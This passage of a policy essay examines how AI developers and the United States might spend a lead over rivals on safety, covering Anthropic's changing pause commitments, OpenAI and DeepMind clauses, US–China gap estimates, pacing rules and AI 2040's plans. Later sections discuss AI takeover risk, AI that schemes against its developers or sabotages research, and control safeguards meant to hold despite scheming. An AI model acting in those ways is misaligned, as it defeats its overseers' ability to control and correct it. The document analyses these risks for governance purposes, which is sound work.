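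OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later restated the promise more loosely, as a clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them late in development, and mentioned no trigger. OpenAI's April 2026 principles left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This approach to the race differs from uniting everyone's efforts behind one careful project.

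### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was much more exact. Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2, defined level 3, and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It also promised to pause training, delay release or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety rules for their level.

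A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would use it to cause a catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that an AI would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) quadrupled. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. A model that didn't trigger the warning at 9.9 units would be tested again at just under 40, still well below 60.

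Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, it would need expert testers to try hard to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail. If a model triggered a warning in testing before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, the pause would last until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold for that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

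Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency in which AI could help prevent an imminent catastrophe, such as one caused by a rogue state's reckless AI development. It would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the rules, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the existence of other companies' dangerous models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk.

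Anthropic's promise to pause didn't depend on its position relative to competitors. A company would have had to pause at the same threshold whether it had a six-month lead or none, and stay paused until the safeguards were ready.

### How the promise loosened

For two years the promise mostly affected how hard Anthropic worked on safeguards. The company switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025. Karnofsky had joined full-time that January to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he believes that without the promise, Anthropic's models would have been much easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with their own priorities, and a public standard gave them a reason to cooperate. He thinks the promise had a more mixed effect on information security.

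The tests were harder to run than Anthropic had expected. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then dropped the fixed margin, because it thought the science of testing couldn't support one, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

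Anthropic also broadened the escape clause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). By May 2025, when this version took effect, the policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. This change nearly reversed the 2023 footnote and came at least nine months before the better-known change.

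The higher safety levels were a bigger problem because they would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments. Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 revision cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strictest standard of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A pause of several years would be longer than almost any lead a company could hope for.

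Karnofsky also thought that the prospect of a pause was harming Anthropic's risk assessments. If a finding of danger would halt a company's main work, its staff will feel pressure to argue that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic already found such judgements difficult. Two weeks before it replaced the policy, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

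### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include most of the demanding safeguards, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

According to press reports, Anthropic would still delay if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different conditions. If Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that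 it has a significant lead.

Anthropic therefore has to wait unless it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, even if it hasn't found that the risk is significant. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Anthropic's biological tests. In that situation, a company would have to stop under the actual text but could carry on under the press version.

In another respect the promise is narrower than the reports suggest, because "highly capable" is a very high bar. Anthropic first defined it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach it:

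- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress could double in speed, probably because of automated research, and look likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic added that steady overall progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon wouldn't trigger the leader's promise either, unless it also met this standard. Other parts of the policy cover such models but don't include a promise to pause.

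Anthropic has made spending its lead on safety a company policy, with limits. If it were in the lead, it would slow down at about the point when AI starts to speed up AI research, and only while its lead was "significant". Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is. If it had a ten-month lead and considered anything under three months insignificant, it would have to wait at most seven months, whether or not it had made its model safe by then.

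A second promise covers the case in which careful rivals are close behind. Together they leave a gap:

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and | What it promises |
|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant |
| competitors are close, and all can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match their safeguards, and delay until it does |
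| competitors are close, and at least one can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |
| it can't tell how close or how careful they are | To use its best judgement |

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If there are five relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all five can is only about 33%. No promise applies in the case that safety strategists worry about most, a close race against a competitor that cuts corners.

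Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in April it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases that the promises don't cover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they don't have to pause, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve their risk report. The report must explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

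### Is a lone pause worth promising?

Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors advanced rapidly.

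The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead, because careless rivals set the pace of AI development only if the pause outlasts the lead. So Anthropic's reasoning supports dropping the promise for a company in a tight race and keeping it for a clear leader, which is roughly what Anthropic did. It doesn't explain why a clear leader should promise to pause only for models that can automate research, and not for models that make biological weapons easier to build.

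Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, added that he thought some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as a chance to overtake, not as a warning. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He compared the situation to a game in which the winning player can most credibly offer a draw. He could imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but had very little confidence that he could write them down in advance as a rule.

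Many readers objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies and that METR's original description had included an escape clause, though he wished that Anthropic's first version hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. The evidence supports the reader's account of how the company presented the promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

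A developer that used METR's escape clause was also supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept the old promise and invoked such a clause when the time came. Karnofsky conceded that this wouldn't obviously have been the wrong choice. Breaking the promise would then have served as a public warning. Anthropic's risk reports may partly serve this purpose, since the company says it will acknowledge in them when its models pose significant risks, but a paragraph in a regular report is easier to overlook.

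Another reader questioned the division of companies into careful and careless, arguing that people should stop calling a company careful if it speeds up to match a careless one. That goes a bit far, because the company might still have better security and do more safety research than its rival. But the objection does expose Anthropic's assumption that it can give up one of its most demanding precautions and still be the developer that people should want in the lead.

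Karnofsky had also written that regulation was nowhere near requiring companies to pause. A reader pointed to the European Union's code of practice for AI, under which a company should proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That rule is closer to the old promise than Karnofsky suggested. But its force depends on who judges what is acceptable, and the reader himself thought companies would judge this by their own safety policies.

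The hardest objection to answer applies to promises in general. One critic said that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can "simply change the commitment any time". Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy, and its board had to approve any changes. But it kept the promise unconditional only while that didn't require too great a sacrifice, and dropped the unconditional form before reaching the levels at which it expected a long pause. Karnofsky said the revision wasn't a response to high risk from existing models. Even if that's true, the critic could still be right that the promise wouldn't have held when it mattered.

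### What rivals' behaviour changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers make allowances for careless competitors too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

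In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI was vague about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked and hadn't yet decided how to respond to Critical abilities.

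In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers used them. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it isn't tied to a particular event, such as a rival's release.

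OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments also treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has clear evidence that no rival is close. OpenAI's trigger is also easier for outsiders to see, since a release is public.

OpenAI's clause is still risky. Once one dangerous system is available, almost any company can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little to the total risk. If several companies weaken theirs in turn, each comparing itself with the last, protections could fall across the industry even though none of them thought it had made much difference. The fourth condition should slow this down by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, but OpenAI could meet it by a very small margin.

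### Why outsiders can't easily check

Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could at least tell what would count as a broken promise. Anthropic would break its promise if its own tests showed that a model was close to level 3 and it continued training before the level 3 security was ready. Outsiders had to trust Anthropic to report the test results honestly, but whether it had kept its promise depended only on facts about Anthropic.

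Suppose that Anthropic has a very powerful model and doesn't pause. It may have concluded that the model isn't "highly capable", it may believe that a rival will soon have one too, it may believe that it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or it may be breaking its promise. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are, how capable everyone else's are, and how Anthropic interprets words such as "soon", "significant" and "strong".

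Anthropic may not know all of this either. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard for the company to learn about its competitors' safeguards, or even the abilities of models they are still training or using only internally. He saw this as a reason not to make stricter promises that depend on rivals. The same difficulty also makes the existing promise easy to avoid without dishonesty, because a company that needs *clear* evidence of its lead before it has to slow down will usually find some doubt, and has no incentive to resolve it.

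A company that is ahead may also have reasons to describe its position differently to different people. Customers and investors like to hear that it leads the field, but under a promise like Anthropic's, leading the field obliges it to stop. Outsiders could compare what the company tells each audience. If it advertised a long lead while telling its board that competitors were about to catch up, that would be some evidence of bad faith. It would not be proof, because a lead in products on sale can differ from a lead in unreleased models.

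Outside reviewers could help, and Anthropic has promised an external review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review at other times. Separately, an outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

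These reviewers can judge whether Anthropic's case for safety is sound, but they are much less able to judge whether the company is in the lead, because they see only Anthropic's internal information. Checking that would take someone with access to several developers' unreleased models, such as a government regulator or an inspector the companies had agreed to admit.

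## Spending a country's lead

A country can have a lead even when none of its companies does. Suppose three American companies are within a month of one another, and the best Chinese company is eight months behind all of them. None of the three could stop for long without falling behind the other two. But if all three stopped together for four months, the United States would still be ahead. From 2024 onwards, several proposals treated the lead as belonging to the United States or to a group of democracies.

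### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of about two years over their authoritarian rivals at the start of the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid recursive self-improvement. He thought safety might require delaying at some critical moment, perhaps for six months in the middle of the explosion, or devoting a large share of computing power to alignment research. A six-month delay would use about a quarter of the lead he wanted.

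Aschenbrenner thought every month mattered, partly because a longer lead would give the United States time to be careful. If its lead were only two months, he expected it to race through the intelligence explosion for fear that China would get there first, unable to slow down for important decisions. He also thought the lead would decide who held military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be about as decisive, and thought a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

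The military argument makes the safety argument harder to act on. If a few months could decide which country dominates the world, a government will be very reluctant to give up six months for safety. Aschenbrenner also wrote in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable one another's data centres before any of them gained a permanent lead, and a pause by the leader would give its rivals more time to try.

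He considered an early treaty "fanciful" because the rewards for cheating would be too great. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. A country that secretly pushed ahead in AI for a few months might gain everything. He wanted to offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

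Aschenbrenner didn't think the United States would have a two-year lead to spend unless its AI companies improved their security. He expected that within a few years, American companies' better algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But their security was so poor that he expected China to steal the algorithms or the finished models. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to tighten security at the companies, because such a theft would leave no time for safety work.

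### More computing power for the company that slows down

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, has one ending in which the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, slows down. The US government combines the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain more computing power. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, abandons its most advanced AI and works on safer systems whose reasoning people can read. *How to pace the US frontier*, a later AI Futures Project post on regulation, cites this ending as an example of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to control the supply of computing power.

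Taking chips from the other American companies doesn't increase the country's total, but it puts more of them in the one project that has to stay ahead of China. It also removes OpenBrain's domestic competition, so the company can give up several months of its lead without another American company overtaking it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, doubling OpenBrain's computing power with the extra chips might gain it roughly four to seven months, which it could use for a slowdown of similar length.

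This method of getting a lead is dangerous in itself, because one company and the officials who oversee it would control the most powerful AI in the world. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also thought the ending was more a "hail mary pass" than a strategy, written to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

### Anthropic wants to keep the lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop China from getting advanced chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China can't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

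The paper gives some of the usual reasons for wanting more time. It predicts that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models without prudent safety measures and governments would be reluctant to regulate. A long lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. Anthropic also expected safety talks with China to go best while the American advantage was large.

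But Anthropic committed only to keeping the lead. The paper doesn't specify a level of ability at which American companies should slow down, or how many months of the lead they should give up. In the hopeful scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. Amodei's three-step plan for pacing came later in the year.

The promise to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't fill this gap. It applies only if no competitor, American or foreign, will soon have a comparable model. If the United States were two years ahead of China but Anthropic were only a month ahead of OpenAI, the promise would not apply. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it would profit from a longer American lead whether or not anyone spent the extra time on safety.

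### How far ahead is the United States?

Most recent estimates that give the American lead over China in months are well below a year. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use to score exams. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ (theta) and each task as a question with a difficulty δ (delta). The model's chance of solving the task is

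σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability pulls ahead. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured how many months apart they were.

The scores also show how large an eight-month gap in capability can be. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

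DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its model was level with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, which are harder to train for.

Epoch AI has found a similar gap over a longer period. On its index of overall capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap may have been shorter in 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, though this comparison isn't between countries.

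The evidence on hacking ability, which matters a great deal to governments, is mixed. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed a leading Chinese model significantly below the newest frontier models. But Anthropic says another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, took only about eight months to come close to Mythos. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricted chips and distillation.

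Some widely reported figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. Caixin Global (2026) cited a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October.

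A small percentage gap can still mean a lead of many months, especially on tests that are nearly too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 got 97% on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a private test of software engineering, they got 44% and 78%. Percentage gaps are therefore a poor guide to how long the United States could pause.

Even an estimate in months depends on a choice of method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 pointed out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose a Chinese model released in December is better than the best American model of March but worse than the best one of June. Its lag is nine months measured from the March model and six measured from the June model. CAISI's trend lines avoid this choice by smoothing out the releases, which seems the best approach.

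All these comparisons leave out internal models, such as Mythos before its release, so the true American lead may at times have been longer than the public one. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and Anthropic noted in its paper that they seemed to be keeping more of their best ones private.

### A lead in chips

The American lead in computing power is larger, at about ten to one by Alexander's estimate in his post on the race with China. Slowing down affects this lead differently, because a country that stops improving its models still has its chips and can keep building data centres. If China came too close, the United States could restart with more computing power than it had when it stopped.

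Alexander used the ratio to argue that ordinary safety rules would shorten a country's lead very little. He estimated that the laws then under discussion, which would mostly require companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities, might add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, losing 2% of it shortens the lead by about three to six days.

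By comparison, Alexander cited a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about 2:1. By the same conversion, a drop from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. These figures are very rough, but the difference is so large that a government worried about its lead should probably worry about chip sales first. The figures don't cover a pause, which would shorten the lead far more than the rules he had in mind.

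### What a pause costs when the rival is copying

A four-month pause uses up less than four months of lead if the rival's progress comes partly from copying the leader. When the leader stops producing better models, the rival has fewer new discoveries to imitate and no stronger outputs to train on.

Let *c* be the share of the rival's normal progress that comes from copying and that the pause prevents. The rival then moves at 1 − *c* times its normal speed. A pause of *P* months shortens the lead by (1 − *c*)*P* months, and a lead of *L* months runs out after *L*/(1 − *c*) months of pausing. If that share is half, a four-month pause shortens the lead by only about two months.

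| Share of progress lost | Lead used up by a four-month pause | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months |
| One quarter | 3 months | 8 months |
| One half | 2 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 1 month | 24 months |

The AI Futures Project made estimates that imply something close to the third row. It put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. For a six-month lead to last a year, China would have to progress at half its current speed. It would have to slow by two thirds if the lead is four months, and by one third if it is eight.

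A pause probably slows a rival less at the start. A rival that is six months behind still has six months of American work to learn from, through models it can use and ideas that have already leaked. It may slow down sharply only as it nears the frontier. Two short pauses could therefore use up more of the lead than one long pause of the same total length, since the rival would spend more of the time catching up on old discoveries. China might also respond to a pause by spending more on its own research.

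Copying also makes a lead harder to build. If a rival can steal or imitate each new model, a leader that goes faster also speeds up its rival, which is one reason to think that racing between countries may be self-defeating. The AI Futures Project thought that China might get superhuman AI right after American companies did, because the companies' security couldn't keep out a determined state. It suggested that the United States might have a larger lead at the point of superhuman AI if it slowed down while it improved its security.

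### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project published these estimates in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies called for tools to pace AI development. It tentatively proposed four kinds of rule that the US government could impose by itself:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies would stop improving their best models, including internal ones. To enforce this, the government could make them use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It would need little preparation, and the group saw it as a stopgap.
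- *A division of computing power.* Companies might have to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
- *Older models for AI research.* A company could use a model in its own research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

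Dividing computing power between safety and capabilities research requires telling the two apart, which regulators would find very hard. The group's solution was to make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then also help its rivals improve theirs. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant.

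The rule about older models has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the company loses little. This could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research and pass its own goals on to the next model.

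The AI Futures Project considered the limit on risk the best of the four if regulators could run it well. Companies could go faster when they had strong evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even if those were less efficient. A fixed division of computing power gains most of its extra time early, when the group thinks time is less valuable. But a limit on risk depends on the assessors' judgement, so companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

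The group illustrated the limit on risk with figures given "for the sake of example". Suppose AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to get from automating all coding to beating top human experts at almost everything, and that this pace carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit might reduce the risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group calculated that, for three frontier companies, this meant an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

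That monthly limit works only if the slowdown adds little time. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month together create a risk of about 42% over 18 months. If pacing stretched the period by a year, to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of nearly 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6%. A government that slowed development to reduce risk would therefore need to lower the monthly limit as it lengthened the slowdown.

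Even if everything worked, a 40% chance of takeover would be appalling. The AI Futures Project pointed out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. It argued for acting anyway because the alternative in its example was worse, and because China might do the same. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before it lost its lead.

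This last option makes a one-sided slowdown less risky, but it lets China largely decide when the slowdown ends. The group thought that domestic rules could gain "at most a year or so". If alignment took three years, the United States would have to start racing again with most of the work undone.

### Burning the lead, fighting China or making a deal

*AI 2040*, published a month earlier, sets out what an American president might do about this at the end of the decade. Mowshowitz's summary lists five plans:

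- *Plan A* is a slowdown agreed with China.
- *Plan B* is to fight China, which means trying to sabotage other countries' projects to gain time.
- *Plan C* is to "burn the lead", roughly as in *AI 2027*.
- *Plan D* is to race to superintelligence.
- *Plan S* is to shut down the development of more advanced AI.

Under Plan C, the United States slows down as far as China's progress allows, which limits the slowdown to about a year. Plan B tries to lengthen the lead by slowing China down, and SmarterX describes it as the work of an American-led coalition. Successful sabotage might gain more time than a pause, but China could retaliate against American data centres and would have little reason to trust an American offer afterwards.

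The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A mainly because an international deal could provide far more time than the lead can. It thought such a deal might gain years, potentially decades, and the deal in the scenario gains ten years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two countries could make such a deal without trusting each other. Each would assume that the other was trying to cheat, and they would proceed in three steps:

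1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the existing chips from sales records and from the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready.

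The two governments would then set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI under strict safeguards to work on alignment.

Aschenbrenner imagined a country breaking an agreement and winning within months. The AI Futures Project calculated that under Plan A, a country with only the missing 1.5% of chips would instead need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on AI development continuing to need large amounts of computing power. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspections of big data centres nearly useless. Plan A includes measures to slow research on algorithms, and Alexander cited the steady improvement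 of chips and algorithms as a reason not to let the deal last for decades.

In Plan A, the United States gives up its whole lead at once in exchange for China's agreement to slow down, instead of using it up month by month. This is a good trade if the lead would otherwise provide a year and the deal lasts for ten. China has reason to accept because it is behind. Alexander wrote that an enforced tie would suit China better than a race it was losing. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also expected China to be most cooperative when the American lead was large, although Aschenbrenner wanted to wait until the race was effectively won.

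The deal may well not last that long. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noted that the scenario's own estimate was a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Its individual authors gave Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening at all. Friedman objected that a scenario can't properly test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The plan was offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, which answers part of this objection, but a government that follows the recommendation still needs to know what to do if China refuses.

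If the deal collapsed after several years, the United States would restart the race roughly level with China, and both countries would have many more chips than before. To prevent a sudden sprint in that case, *AI 2040* proposes destroying the computing power built since the deal. That would help restore the old pace of progress, but it wouldn't restore the American lead.

By August, the AI Futures Project thought it might be better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and seek a deal with China afterwards. Domestic rules are quicker to introduce and would give regulators practice. But they would also use up some of the lead, and China would gain less from a deal that enforced a tie if it had almost caught up. The United States would therefore do better to open negotiations early in a domestic slowdown, while a deal would still improve China's position significantly.

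## The AI 2040 roadmap for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months

*AI 2040* recommends an international deal, but Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both the scenario and the 2022 case for buying time, also published an alignment roadmap alongside it for a company that has to manage without a deal. The company is in the lead, nobody is making its rivals slow down, and it has between a month and a year before one of them overtakes it. The roadmap covers when the company should pause, how much of its lead it should use, and what should end the pause.

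Before the scenario was published, Greenblatt (2025) used the name "Plan C" in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* for a leading company willing to spend a lead of 2 to 9 months on safety. His plans ran from A, with the most effort put into safety, to E, with almost none. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He thought people should mostly work on the cases in between, C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

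### A willing company with too little time

The roadmap assumes that the company's leaders will make major sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. They still lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning. The rivals behind them may be American or foreign. The same advice would suit a US government willing to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, but unwilling to sabotage China's projects.

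A company with this lead can't expect to become confident that its AI is safe. It will sometimes have to go ahead at substantial risk because a rival's AI would be even more dangerous. Karnofsky's Magma faced the same choice with a lead of at least six months. Greenblatt and Larsen called the roadmap a very rough draft and expected real companies to do something much less reasonable.

### The four phases

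| Phase | Starts when | Ends when | The company's main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already started | AI makes research labour three times as fast | Get ready for more dangerous AI |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI passes that mark | The pause begins | Keep AI under control and get good safety work out of it |
| Pause | AI could take over safety research, if it were aligned | The company hands over to AI | Make the AI trustworthy enough |
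| After handoff | AI takes over | No fixed end | Leave AI to manage its successors and the company's rivals |

Preparation ends when AI either speeds up the company's research labour more than threefold or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. Clymer also chose a threefold speed-up as his main threshold.

Greenblatt and Larsen think that before this point, AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly and not useful enough to transform safety research. In the second phase, the AI might be capable enough to do serious damage, and it might be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while secretly working against them. It can also do a lot of useful research. So the company keeps making its AI more capable, relies on safeguards that should hold even if the AI is scheming, and has it work on safety and on gaining more time.

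### Where the pause begins

By default, the company stops increasing its AI's general capabilities when the AI becomes capable enough for a handoff. The roadmap builds on Redwood Research's February 2026 essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which describes a handoff in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as careless rivals, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep control of longer-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

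The threshold is the lowest level of general ability at which such a handoff could work if the AI were also aligned and the company had fixed a few specific weaknesses. An AI can reach this level while plotting against the company, so reaching it is a signal to stop and examine the AI, not evidence that the AI is safe.
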